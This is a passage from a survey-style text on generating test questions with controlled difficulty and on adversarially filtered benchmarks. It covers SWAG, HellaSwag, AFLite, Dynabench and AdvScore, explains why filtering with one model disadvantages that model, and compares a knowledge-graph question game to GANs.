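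1. The program extracts facts from the passage, each in the form of a subject, a relation and an object. Here it finds that Tom Cruise starred in Top Gun, that Tony Scott directed Top Gun, and that Top Gun is a 1986 action film. It links the facts into a graph and merges different mentions of the same thing.
2. It picks the answer and keeps a connected piece of the graph with as many links as the user wants steps.
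3. A version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes a one-step question from the first link: "Which actor who starred in Top Gun?" (The grammar is the generator's own.)
4. A second version of GPT-2 rewrites the question by replacing the film's name with a description from the next link: "What actor starred in the film that was directed by Tony Scott?" The reader now has to find the film before finding the actor.

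The rewriter can also add a condition without changing the existing names. In a third step, it kept the question about Tony Scott's film and added that the film came out in 1986. Such questions need their passage. Without it, the two-step version has many correct answers, because Tony Scott directed more than a dozen films.

Cheng and colleagues made their training data from HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly need two steps. A program split each question into two simpler ones, which gave them before-and-after pairs for the rewriter. Eight annotators judged 200 generated questions of each kind. Of the questions meant to take one step, 70.65 percent did, and 67.74 percent of the intended two-step questions took two. A plain GPT-2 trained on the two-step questions, with no difficulty setting, produced two-step questions 57.1 percent of the time, so their method improved on it by about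 11 percentage points.

The table also gives the exact-match scores of BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on SQuAD, on the questions whose answer key the annotators confirmed.

| Generator | Needed one step | Needed two | Needed three or more | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to one step | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% | 61.8% | 88.2% |
| Set to two steps | 4.3% | 67.7% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 50.6% |
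| Plain GPT-2, no setting | 23.3% | 57.1% | 19.6% | 41.9% | 66.9% |

BERT scored 32 points lower on questions that required a second step, and RoBERTa scored 38 points lower. These gaps are much larger than the 12 points in the reversed-label test, but that test held the sentence and answer constant, while this one compares whole sets of questions. SQuAD also consists mainly of one-step questions, so BERT and RoBERTa were trained on few two-step ones. The drop therefore reflects their training as well as the inherent difficulty of a second step.

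Many of the generated questions had wrong recorded answers, so it was sensible to remove them before the test. The recorded answer was correct for 72 percent of the one-step questions and 69 percent of the two-step ones, compared with 87 percent of the human-written two-step questions in HotpotQA. Some three-step questions were good even though the rewriter had been trained only on turning one-step questions into two-step ones. Beyond three steps, quality fell sharply, with meaningless phrases and repetition, probably because the text had become too long for such a small model.

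The approach assumes that difficulty rises directly with the number of steps, an assumption the survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) states explicitly.

### Difficulty from the names in a question

Two years before Cheng and colleagues, Kumar, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *Difficulty-controllable Multi-hop Question Generation From Knowledge Graphs*, had tried a definition that needed neither answering models nor step counts. A knowledge graph is a large store of facts in the same subject-relation-object form, such as "Norway, official language, Bokmål". Their generator turns a small piece of the graph into a question, and it estimates difficulty from the people, places and things involved:

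difficulty = (1 + hits) / (1 + confidence)

"Hits" is the number of results Wikipedia returns for each name, averaged over the names in the piece of graph. "Confidence" is a name-recognition program's score for how likely it is to have matched the names in the question to the right entries. Both run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The idea is that "John Smith" picks out one person less well than "Elon Musk" and so makes a question more confusing. The formula gives 1.5 for hits of 0.8 and confidence of 0.2, and 0.58 for hits of 0.1 and confidence of 0.9. The program rescales the result and applies a cut-off to get a label of "easy" or "hard", which the generator receives as an input.

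The formula does not separate ambiguity from fame. Famous names also return many hits, and people usually find questions about famous subjects easier.

From the same subgraph about Bob Dylan, the easy setting produced "where did bob dylan live?" and the hard setting produced "where did the subject of the film 'I'm Not There' live?" The second question is clearly harder, but mainly because it takes an extra step, which the formula does not count.

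Kumar and colleagues had four people judge 50 generated questions, but the results are weak evidence that the difficulty setting works. Two versions of the generator produced the right difficulty level in 56 to 68 percent of cases, while guessing between two levels would be right about 50 percent of the time. An older generator with no method of its own for modelling difficulty scored 48 percent on one dataset and 58 percent on the other. The judges agreed with each other only about half the time (44 to 53 percent for the new generator).

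### A scale built from many answering models

The definitions so far give two levels or a small whole number of steps. Item response theory offers a continuous scale. In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, Tomikawa and Uto (2025) trained a generator to target points on that scale, using RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions that English teachers wrote for exams.

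The researchers needed many test-takers to place the questions on the difficulty scale, so they used programs instead of students. They took ten pre-trained language models of the BERT family and retrained the last layer of each on ten different amounts of data, producing 100 models of varying skill. They dropped those that scored below 30 percent, little better than guessing, and kept 77. They used these models' right and wrong answers to assign a difficulty to each of the 87,866 training questions. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to write a question and four candidate answers for a given passage and a requested difficulty between −3 and 3.

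This first stage trains the model to imitate questions but doesn't specifically penalise those of the wrong difficulty, so Tomikawa and Uto added a second stage, direct preference optimization. This method trains a language model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the earlier model as the baseline. Here the prompt was a passage with a requested difficulty, the better output was the teacher's question of that difficulty, and the worse one was a random other question about the same passage. These pairs require no new questions, but the random question sometimes has nearly the requested difficulty too, in which case the generator learns nothing useful from the pair.

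The researchers generated questions for 300 passages at 61 difficulty settings and gave them to the 77 answering models. The average distance between requested and measured difficulty was 1.41 units after the first stage and 1.07 after the second. On average across many questions the control looks excellent:

| Requested difficulty | After imitation only | After preference training | GPT-4.1 mini with 30 sets of examples |
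|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.25 | −1.89 | −1.22 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −1.55 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.18 | −1.21 |

Difficulty control is much looser for a single question. If a tester requests a question that a given model should answer correctly half the time, a miss of 1.07 units changes the model's chance of answering correctly to either 26 or 74 percent. Averaged over all settings, a question gave 0.186 units of information about a test-taker whose ability equalled the requested difficulty, compared with 0.163 before preference training and a maximum of 0.25. For the same information, a tester would need about a third more of these questions than of questions that exactly matched the requested difficulty.

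Prompting alone may not be enough to control difficulty, as the last column shows. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from 2025, received 30 worked examples at each of the three levels and still wrote easy questions whichever level was requested.

Preference training did little to reduce the number of questions without exactly one correct option. GPT-4.1 mini judged 76 percent of the generated questions to have exactly one, compared with 72 percent before this second stage and 91 percent for the teachers' own questions. The Rasch model, the version of item response theory used here, gives every question the same discrimination, so it can only rate a question with no correct option as difficult. The 76 percent pools three difficulty levels, so it does not show whether the faulty questions are concentrated among the harder ones.

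Leite and Lopes Cardoso (2025), in *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control*, used the same kind of labels with far fewer resources: five answering models, about 10,600 questions on fairy tales, and a generator with under a billion parameters. The generator accepted one of five difficulty levels and, in one version, also a type of content, such as a character's feelings or the cause of an event. When only difficulty was set, all five answering models did steadily worse as the level rose. When both were set, the easiest and hardest levels stayed distinct but the middle ones became hard to distinguish. Merging three of the five levels into one made the control more consistent.

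Leite and Lopes Cardoso's analysis shows that the answers to harder questions contained more new wording. In the answers to easy questions, 10 percent of the three-word sequences did not occur in the story, compared with 49 percent at the hardest level. The answering models had learned from SQuAD to extract answers from the text, so they could hardly give an answer in new words, however well they followed the story. The generator had apparently learned to make questions harder in this way. Some of the remaining difficulty came from errors: in a sample of 100 question-answer pairs, 14 contained invented content and 10 made no sense. One asked why a neighbour wanted to own a meadow and gave the answer "He wanted to have the meadow." Leite and Lopes Cardoso acknowledge that such pairs may inflate the measured difficulty.

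### Longer paths through a knowledge graph

By 2026 a language model could do most of what had required special training in Cheng and colleagues' work. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to build a knowledge graph from Wikipedia articles on a topic. The user sets a depth, and the program follows paths of that many links through the graph. GPT-4o-mini writes a multiple-choice question from the facts along each path, with three wrong answers. The same model then checks every question against five criteria, including that it has a single correct answer supported by the evidence, and discards any question that fails one.

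The researchers made questions on history, biology and mathematics at depths 1 and 3. Every model they tested did worse at depth 3 in every subject. The table gives averages over the three subjects.

| Who answers | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| Mistral Large | 94.1% | 85.0% | 9.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.8% | 85.3% | 8.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.7% | 82.2% | 11.5 |
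| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 77.5% | 72.3% | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 8.4 |
| People | 97.8% | 90.1% | 7.7 |

The setting reliably changes difficulty in the intended direction, but the effect is small. Faulty questions do not explain the drop, because experts who checked 100 questions per subject and depth found about as many faults at depth 3 as at depth 1. In 4 to 6 of every 100, the evidence did not support the recorded answer. Greater depth may not be the only cause, because the wrong options also became more tempting at depth 3, judging by how a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, spread its probability over the four options.

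The graph made the questions harder for the same small model. The model answered every question correctly at both difficulty levels when GPT-4o-mini wrote them without source material, and at least 98 percent when GPT-4o-mini had the Wikipedia passages and the checking step but no graph. With the full method, it scored 84 to 87 percent at depth 1 and 66 to 79 percent at depth 3. As with Tomikawa and Uto's prompts, only asking a language model for a harder question had almost no effect on difficulty.

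All six models in the table date from 2024. The best already got 87 percent right at the harder setting, which leaves little room to distinguish between the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Failure or structure

The choice of label for training a generator matters mainly if the two kinds measure different things. In *Simple or Complex?*, Bi, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared them. They objected that labels from answering models depend on how good those models are, and proposed a score based on five features of the text: the number of clauses in the question, the number of modifiers, how well the passage keeps to one topic, how often the passage mentions the question's subjects, and how far those subjects are from the answer. The last feature is similar to the hint Gao and colleagues had given their generator.

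On HotpotQA, whose questions are already labeled easy or hard, the five-feature score matched those labels with an F1 of 0.958. Labels based on whether answering models succeeded had an F1 of 0.736, as the models answered 34 percent of the hard questions correctly and failed 19 percent of the easy ones. Bi and colleagues correctly conclude that a model's success is an unreliable guide to complexity, but the comparison favors their score because they tuned its cut-off on HotpotQA's labels. A tester who wants to know where a model fails would also care more about the easy questions it got wrong.

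The structural labels did separate the settings more clearly. Given a passage about an Australian car race, their own generator's simple question was "How long is the track?" Its complex question asked for the length of the track that hosted a particular twelve-hour race in 2013, so the reader first had to work out which track that was. Annotators rated the complexity of its HotpotQA questions at 1.3 out of 5 on the simple setting and 3.4 on the complex one. Gao and colleagues' design scored 2.7 on both.

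A question's structure does not always predict how often people get it wrong. Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya (2026), in *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs*, generated 156 trivia questions from a knowledge graph and collected about 38 human answers to each. They tried to predict the error rate from nine measurable properties, including whether the question took one step or two. The best model explained 52 percent of the variation. Leaving out the number of steps did not make the predictions worse, and leaving it out together with one other property raised the figure to 58 percent, although that gain could be chance because only about 31 questions were held back for testing. The best predictor of errors was how closely the wrong options resembled the question in meaning. The hardest question, which 97.5 percent of people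 got wrong, had two valid answers, a flaw the automatic checks had missed.

A step count also stays fixed as models improve. One extra step lowered RoBERTa's score by 38 points in 2021, while two extra links lowered GPT-4o's by 8 in the 2026 test. The questions and formats differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two-step questions in Bamboogle lost their adversarial effect in much the same way. A generator trained on models' failures can keep up if someone reruns the newest models and retrains it on the results. But its "hard" label will still cover three-step inferences, answers that the passage words differently and wrong answer keys, without distinguishing between them.

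## Whether a test built to defeat one model is fair to others, 2018–2025

Labels and tests based on one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. RoBERTa scored lower than BERT on only one of the three question sets in *Beat the AI*, the one written to defeat RoBERTa. That result may reflect how Bartolo and colleagues chose the questions more than how well the two models read.

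### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering tries questions or wrong answers on a model and keeps the ones that defeat it. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it in *SWAG* to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption and the start of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", followed by four endings. The correct ending, here "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", usually comes from the real next caption.

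When people write wrong candidates, they tend to leave clues in the length and wording, much like the "not" in SNLI's contradictions. The filter was meant to remove such clues. It works like this:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption, and the program assigns nine of them to the question.
2. The program splits the questions at random, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.
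3. On the training part, it trains a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones. The classifier combines four simple models that look at style, such as sentence length and word choice.
4. In the test part, it finds generated endings that the classifier easily recognises as fake. It replaces up to two per question with endings that the classifier finds more convincing.
5. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier stops getting worse.

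The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. Crowdworkers then removed generated endings that were gibberish or as good as the real one. People answered 88 percent of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60 percent.

BERT soon reached 86 percent on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that it still scored 74.8 percent when it was given only the endings, without the caption. SWAG's filter had removed the clues that its own simple classifiers could detect, but BERT relied on others. For a new test, HellaSwag, they generated the endings with GPT, a stronger language model, and filtered them with BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two sizes. BERT-Large then scored 47.3 percent, and people scored 95.6.

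Even so, BERT-Large scored higher than every other model on the test it had filtered, with GPT second at 41.7 percent. BERT-Large was much stronger than most of its rivals, and the human checks had also made the questions easier for it by replacing some of the endings. The disadvantage of being the filter is clearer in the questions based on how-to articles, before any human checks. BERT-Large scored about 41 percent on these when it had done the filtering itself, and 63 percent when the smaller BERT-Base had done it.

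*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), a method that takes less computation. It filters existing questions, so it needs no surplus of wrong candidate answers, and it does not retrain a large model in every round. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes it in full. A model such as RoBERTa, trained on a small sample, first turns every question into a list of numbers. The program then splits the questions at random many times. Each time, it trains a simple linear classifier on one part and uses it to predict the answers in the other. A question's predictability score is the share of its predictions that are correct, so 45 correct predictions out of 50 give a score of 0.9. The program removes the highest-scoring questions above a threshold and repeats the process with the rest. It stops when too few questions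 qualify for removal or the set reaches a minimum size.

The reasoning is that if such a crude classifier can predict the answer, the question probably contains a giveaway. This seems partly true. On SNLI, a RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 72.0 percent before filtering and 48.5 percent afterwards, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also remove questions that are easy for legitimate reasons.

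### What selection does to a ranking

Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0 on them and B scores 60 percent. The test puts two equally able models 60 points apart, and filtering with B instead would have reversed their scores.

Real models share many of their errors, which shrinks the gap. Let r be the correlation between A's and B's right-or-wrong results. The share of the pool that A fails and B answers is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − r), and dividing by the 0.4 that A fails gives

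B's score on the kept questions = 0.6 × (1 − r)

B scores 30 percent with a correlation of 0.5 and 6 percent with a correlation of 0.9. The gap disappears only if the two models fail exactly the same questions.

There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among accurate models, and two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Neither figure gives r directly, since both leave out the questions that only one model failed. There must be many such questions, because 98.4 percent of the Colombian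 questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Some of A's failures are also bad luck. Suppose A always answers 500 of the questions correctly, always fails 300, and has an even chance on the other 200. In a typical run it fails 400, the 300 plus half of the 200. If the tester asks those 400 again, A will answer about 50 correctly, or 12.5 percent. The retrained copies in *Beat the AI* answered a similar share of their sets correctly, 12 to 19 percent. Retesting measures A's weaknesses more accurately, but it does not make the comparison with B fair, because B still scores 60 percent if its errors are independent of A's.

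If A keeps failing a valid question in a filtered set, that shows a weakness in A, regardless of how other models do. But the set cannot show that A is worse than B, because nobody looked for B's failures. In the example with independent errors, B also fails 400 questions, and the tester threw away 240 of them.

The tester could instead keep every question that at least one of the two models fails. That leaves 640 questions, of which A and B each answer 240 correctly, or 37.5 percent, so their scores are equal again. But a third model of the same ability, whose errors are independent of theirs, would score 60 percent and appear far better than both.

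### How large the penalty is in practice

The SNLI experiments by Le Bras and colleagues show how much the choice of filter can matter. The table gives accuracy on the full set and on versions filtered with three models. Each model was retrained for each version. ESIM is an older neural network, and the variant used for filtering differed slightly from the one tested.

| Who answers | All of SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
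|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The three models keep the same order throughout, but the gaps between them change. BERT scores 1.3 points below RoBERTa on the full set, 5.6 points below when RoBERTa is the filter, and 9.6 points below when BERT is the filter.

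Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 models of 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used four tests: SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQA. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training questions and then removed easy questions from a separate test set. They filtered each test with each of the 18 models, scored all 18 on every filtered version, and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

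Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all models. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent. The models' ranking also changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues point out that these changes could be mostly noise. The scores were bunched between 35 and 45 percent, close to chance, so a few questions could move a model several places.

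The researchers also found that when they filtered a test with the same model they were ranking, that model usually fell several places and never rose. Noise is a poor explanation for this, because random reshuffling would have pushed some of the models up. The filtered rankings still had some value, since the stronger models on Cosmos QA and Social IQA tended to stay above the weaker ones whatever the filter. However, the stronger filters kept more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so part of any ranking depended on disputed answers.

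There is less evidence for tests that people write against a model. ANLI is a set of sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote in three rounds to fool the latest model. RoBERTa, the target in the second and third rounds, scored clearly below chance on both, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in the *Beat the AI* questions, but only two of their 18 models had been targets, and they drew no firm conclusion.

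Newer tests often drop a question if too many models on a panel answer it correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a model's own vote on such a panel can never raise its score, as long as the tester scores the same answers that were counted as votes. If an outside model replaced model A on the panel, the test would change only on questions where that one vote decided the outcome and the two models disagreed. On those questions, A's vote keeps the ones A fails and removes the ones A solves.

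Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from old test results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, being on an eight-model panel lowered a model's score by 6.5 points, and being on a 64-model panel lowered it by 1.0. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the penalty fell from 4.1 points with eight models to 0.4 with 96. When the panel's members answered the same programming tasks in a prompt format that had not been used for the voting, the penalty with eight models fell to 1.2 points. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, the other models of that family lost about 0.7 points compared with similar models from other families. These penalties are small next to the 60 points in the example, but the gaps between the best models on a leaderboard are often smaller still.

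MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of this kind, excludes the MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight models were from the Llama 2 family. On the remaining MMLU questions, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order had reversed by more than chance would explain. In every pair, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. A later review also removed questions, so the eight-model filter may not account for all of these reversals. Among models that were unrelated to the eight and scored clearly above guessing, the order changed no more than it would have on a random subset of the same size.

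Comparing two models is therefore safest when neither they nor any closely related model helped filter the questions. Li recommends that test makers name the models on the filtering panel and report those models' scores separately.

### Skills that drop out of the test

Filtering can also make a test less complete. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a test of reading should cover everything reading requires, including what current models do well. A filter removes questions on skills its model has mastered, so the test will not penalise a later model that has lost one of those skills. Crowdworkers in the randomized comparison by Kaushik and colleagues did something similar when they learned to avoid date questions because BERT was good at them.

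Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives. A new model can reach the top of a filtered leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the filter model, or just by making different ones, which the test has few questions to expose. A developer could do this deliberately by avoiding the filter model's training data. Bowman and Dahl add in a footnote that any imperfect model would fail a test made up entirely of its own errors, and that nobody would consider such a test reasonable.

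*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar test, shows how far a score on a filtered test can be from ordinary performance. Leading models scored near chance at spotting grammatical errors selected for difficulty. On ordinary errors, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bowman and Dahl prefer larger ordinary tests with carefully checked answers, but these become expensive as models improve. Detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80 to 81. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 questions with ten human judgements each would cost over $1 million. Their objection to filtering is convincing, but their alternative does not solve the problem that led people to filter.

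### A target that keeps moving

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend adversarial tests as long as the target model keeps changing. On the Dynabench website, people write questions to fool one of the best current models, and other people check the questions that succeed. Researchers then train a better model, partly on those questions, and it becomes the next target.

Kiela and colleagues discuss most of the objections above. They suggest testing every model on all the earlier rounds and on good ordinary tests, because a later model might forget something that an earlier one could do if people concentrate on one weakness. To avoid depending too much on one target, they would use several models of different designs, each in several copies, though they admit that no such group can represent models that do not exist yet. Scores from different rounds are not comparable,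 but Kiela and colleagues point out that the annual machine translation contests also change their test sets and researchers manage. An ANLI example also cost more to write and check, at about $1.00 compared with $0.50 for SNLI, though it may stay useful for longer.

Repeated rounds address saturation better than unfairness, because each round still collects the failures of its own target, which therefore starts at a disadvantage. Dynabench also records the share of all attempts that fool the model, and this rate does not have the same flaw. For question answering it was 33.7 percent over the first two rounds. If similar people attack two models under the same conditions, the model they fool less often is more robust, at least against those people. The 2021 experiment with generated training questions made this kind of comparison by randomly assigning crowdworkers to models. Bowman and Dahl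 approve of such competitions as an occasional addition to ordinary tests.

### Comparing models with people

Sung and colleagues, who require an adversarial question to be easier for people than for models, turned that requirement into a measure called AdvScore. It gives extra credit to questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. To calculate it, they fitted the two-parameter model of item response theory to 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models, and scored each question by the formula

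AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + κ)

The margin is the chance that a typical skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a typical skilled model does. "Skilled" means above average in ability within their own group. Disagreement measures how much the chance of a correct answer varies among the most able people, and is meant to lower the score of ambiguous questions. The last term, κ, is 1 − exp(−T), where T is the area under the question's information curve. That area equals the discrimination a, because the information a²P(1 − P) is a times the slope of P, the chance of a correct answer, and P rises from 0 to 1.

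For example, suppose a skilled person has a 70 percent chance of answering a question and a skilled model has a 40 percent chance. If disagreement is 0.1 and a is 2, then κ is 0.86 and the question scores 0.3/1.1 × 1.86, or about 0.51. If the two chances were swapped, it would score −0.51.

The disagreement term probably penalizes ambiguous questions less than intended. A very ambiguous question has a discrimination near zero, so the fitted formula gives every expert nearly the same chance of answering it, and disagreement is also near zero. The question still gets a low score, but only because people and models also have nearly the same chance, which leaves almost no margin between them.

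Sung and colleagues compared three existing sets with AdvQA, a new one they made themselves. The table gives averages over each set's questions.

| Question set | Margin | Disagreement | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Bamboogle is as good as AdvQA at separating strong test-takers from weak ones, but it has the lowest AdvScore because models do better on it than people do. It could still be useful for ranking models. AdvScore cannot rank them because it combines the skilled models into one typical model. However, this also means that if only one model fails a question, that failure raises the question's AdvScore only slightly.

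AdvQA came from a 2023 writing competition. The writers could see the guesses of several small models as they typed, much as the TrickMe writers had. They produced 399 questions, which editors and expert players cut to 182. Questions that needed common sense or dealt with everyday life tended to be the most adversarial. One of the better ones asks which play you get by subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Both are among the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*.

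Sung and colleagues also used AdvScore to measure the decline of TrickMe, FM2 and Bamboogle between 2020 and 2024. They recalculated it for each year as new models came out, and AdvQA declined the least of the four sets. The general decline is believable, but the early part of the curve is based on very few models, and the only one from 2020 is a retrieval system called DPR. AdvQA's smaller decline is also less impressive than it looks, because its writers were working in 2023 and most of the five-year record tests their questions on models that were already old. Only models released after the competition could show whether AdvQA lasts, and the newest of those in the study date from 2024.

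AdvScore also needs answers from many people, some of them experts. Collecting those answers is manageable for 182 questions but much harder for the thousands that a program writes.

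## Training a question writer and an answering model against each other, 2022–2023

Dynabench needs people to write and check the questions in every round, and researchers to train the next target model. *Knowledge Graph Quality Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that runs such rounds unaided by writing its own questions, marking the answers and retraining the answering model. The system adjusts the questions until the answering model gets between 50 and 52 percent of them right, a range called the target accuracy band.

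Li, Zou and colleagues proposed comparing two knowledge graphs through a question-and-answer game, with the winner counted as the better graph. A knowledge graph stores facts in subject-relation-object form, and Kumar and colleagues had generated questions from such facts. These graphs can contain errors and gaps, so anyone choosing between two needs a way to tell which is better. Existing methods either calculated quality measures from the stored facts or tested the stages of a graph's construction. Li, Zou and colleagues objected that these methods expose the graph's contents, which its owner may want to keep private, and that they rate the data more than what a program can do with it.

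### Questions made by removing a node

In a knowledge graph, each person, place or thing is a node, and each fact is a link between two nodes. To make a question, the program samples a small piece of the graph, called a subgraph, and blanks out one of its nodes. It then offers a list of candidates that includes the missing node.

Take an invented example with two facts, "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw" and "Warsaw, located in, Poland". With Warsaw blanked, the question is

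- Marie Curie, born in, ___
- ___, located in, Poland

and the candidates might be Warsaw, Paris, Oslo and Lima. No one has to turn this into an English sentence, so the awkward grammar of Cheng and colleagues' generator can't arise.

The program already has the answer key, because the key is the node it removed. AddSent needed eight crowdworkers to check that its key still held, and the 2021 generator needed six copies of RoBERTa. Skipping such checks saves a lot of work when a program writes thousands of questions. But errors in the graph become errors in the key. If the graph wrongly records Curie's birthplace as Paris, a model that answers "Warsaw" loses the point. Gaps also cause errors. If the graph lists Curie's field as physics and leaves out chemistry, the program may offer chemistry as a wrong candidate. This is a problem in a system meant to judge graphs, since an answering model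 can lose points for correct answers that the questioner's graph lacks or contradicts.

The answering model is a neural network that uses the remaining facts to choose among the candidates. With four candidates, a model with 51 percent accuracy does about twice as well as chance.

### The training loop

Training goes in rounds:

1. The question writer asks the answering model 1,000 questions.
2. The program marks the answers and splits the questions into those answered correctly and those answered wrongly.
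3. If accuracy is between 50 and 52 percent, training stops.
4. Otherwise, the question writer uses the split to make the next questions harder or easier.
5. The answering model trains on the questions, and the next round begins.

Training also stops after a set number of rounds, whether or not accuracy has reached the band.

Adjusting the question writer and retraining the answering model interfere with each other. The question writer is always one round behind, because its changes are based on the current model's mistakes while a retrained model will answer the next set. Questions that are just hard enough for the old model may be too easy for the new one. Retraining may also make one kind of question easy and leave another as hard as before.

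Chance also matters, because the band is very narrow for a test of 1,000 questions. At a solve rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points if the questions are independent. A model with a true solve rate of exactly 51 percent would land inside the band in only about half of all rounds, while one with a true rate of 48 percent would land there about 10 percent of the time. If the rate stayed at 48 percent for ten rounds, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the model landed in the band at least once and ended the training. A fresh set of questions, drawn by the same method after training stops, would give a fairer estimate of the final accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points.

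Because the band fixes accuracy in advance, the final training score can't measure a graph's quality. Differences between graphs can appear only in how hard the questions became, or in a later contest where scores can vary.

### How this resembles a generative adversarial network

The best-known way of training two models against each other is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a way to produce realistic data such as images. A generator turns random numbers into a picture. A discriminator receives real pictures and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

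V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated pictures

D(x) is the probability the discriminator assigns to picture x being real. The discriminator learns to raise V by giving high probabilities to real pictures and low ones to generated pictures. The generator learns to lower V by making pictures that the discriminator gives high probabilities.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives

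D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

where p_real(x) and p_generated(x) are the probabilities of picture x among the real and the generated pictures. If a picture is three times as likely among the real ones, the best discriminator gives 0.75. When the generator reproduces the real data perfectly, the two probabilities are equal and D(x) is one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V, with the best discriminator in place, reaches its lowest value only at this point.

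The question-answer game alternates like a GAN, with one side's mistakes becoming the other side's training signal, and both games end near one half. In a GAN, that value follows from the mathematics of the game, while in the question game the tester sets it in the stopping rule and could have chosen 70 percent instead. The ideal discriminator gives every picture a one-half probability of being real, whereas an answering model's 51 percent accuracy is an average over its questions.

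Training with a target band also differs from the simplest GAN, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes as a zero-sum game, where one network gains whatever the other loses. The question writer works against the answering model only while accuracy is above 52 percent. Below 50 percent, it makes the questions easier, which would raise the model's score. Without that lower limit, the writer could keep making questions harder and would tend to produce ones that nobody can answer.

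The generator in a GAN gets much more detailed guidance than the question writer does. A GAN trains by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how a small change to each number inside a neural network would change the result, so the discriminator's feedback gives a direction of change for every part of the picture. Questions cannot be changed in such small steps, because the number of candidates must be whole and a fact is either in the subgraph or missing from it. The question writer must therefore be adjusted using only a list of right and wrong answers.

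GANs also have real data to check the generator against. A generator that produces nonsense will usually do badly, because the discriminator can learn to recognise it. The accuracy score in the question game does not protect against faulty questions in this way.

Neither kind of training is guaranteed to work in practice. The GAN proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution of pictures and that the discriminator reaches its best state at every step. Real neural networks do not meet these conditions, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still classes the usual training procedures as practical methods that do not solve the game exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator can collapse and produce almost the same output every time. A question writer could fail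 similarly by repeating one successful trick, especially if the answering model learned too slowly to counter it.

### Tuning by rule

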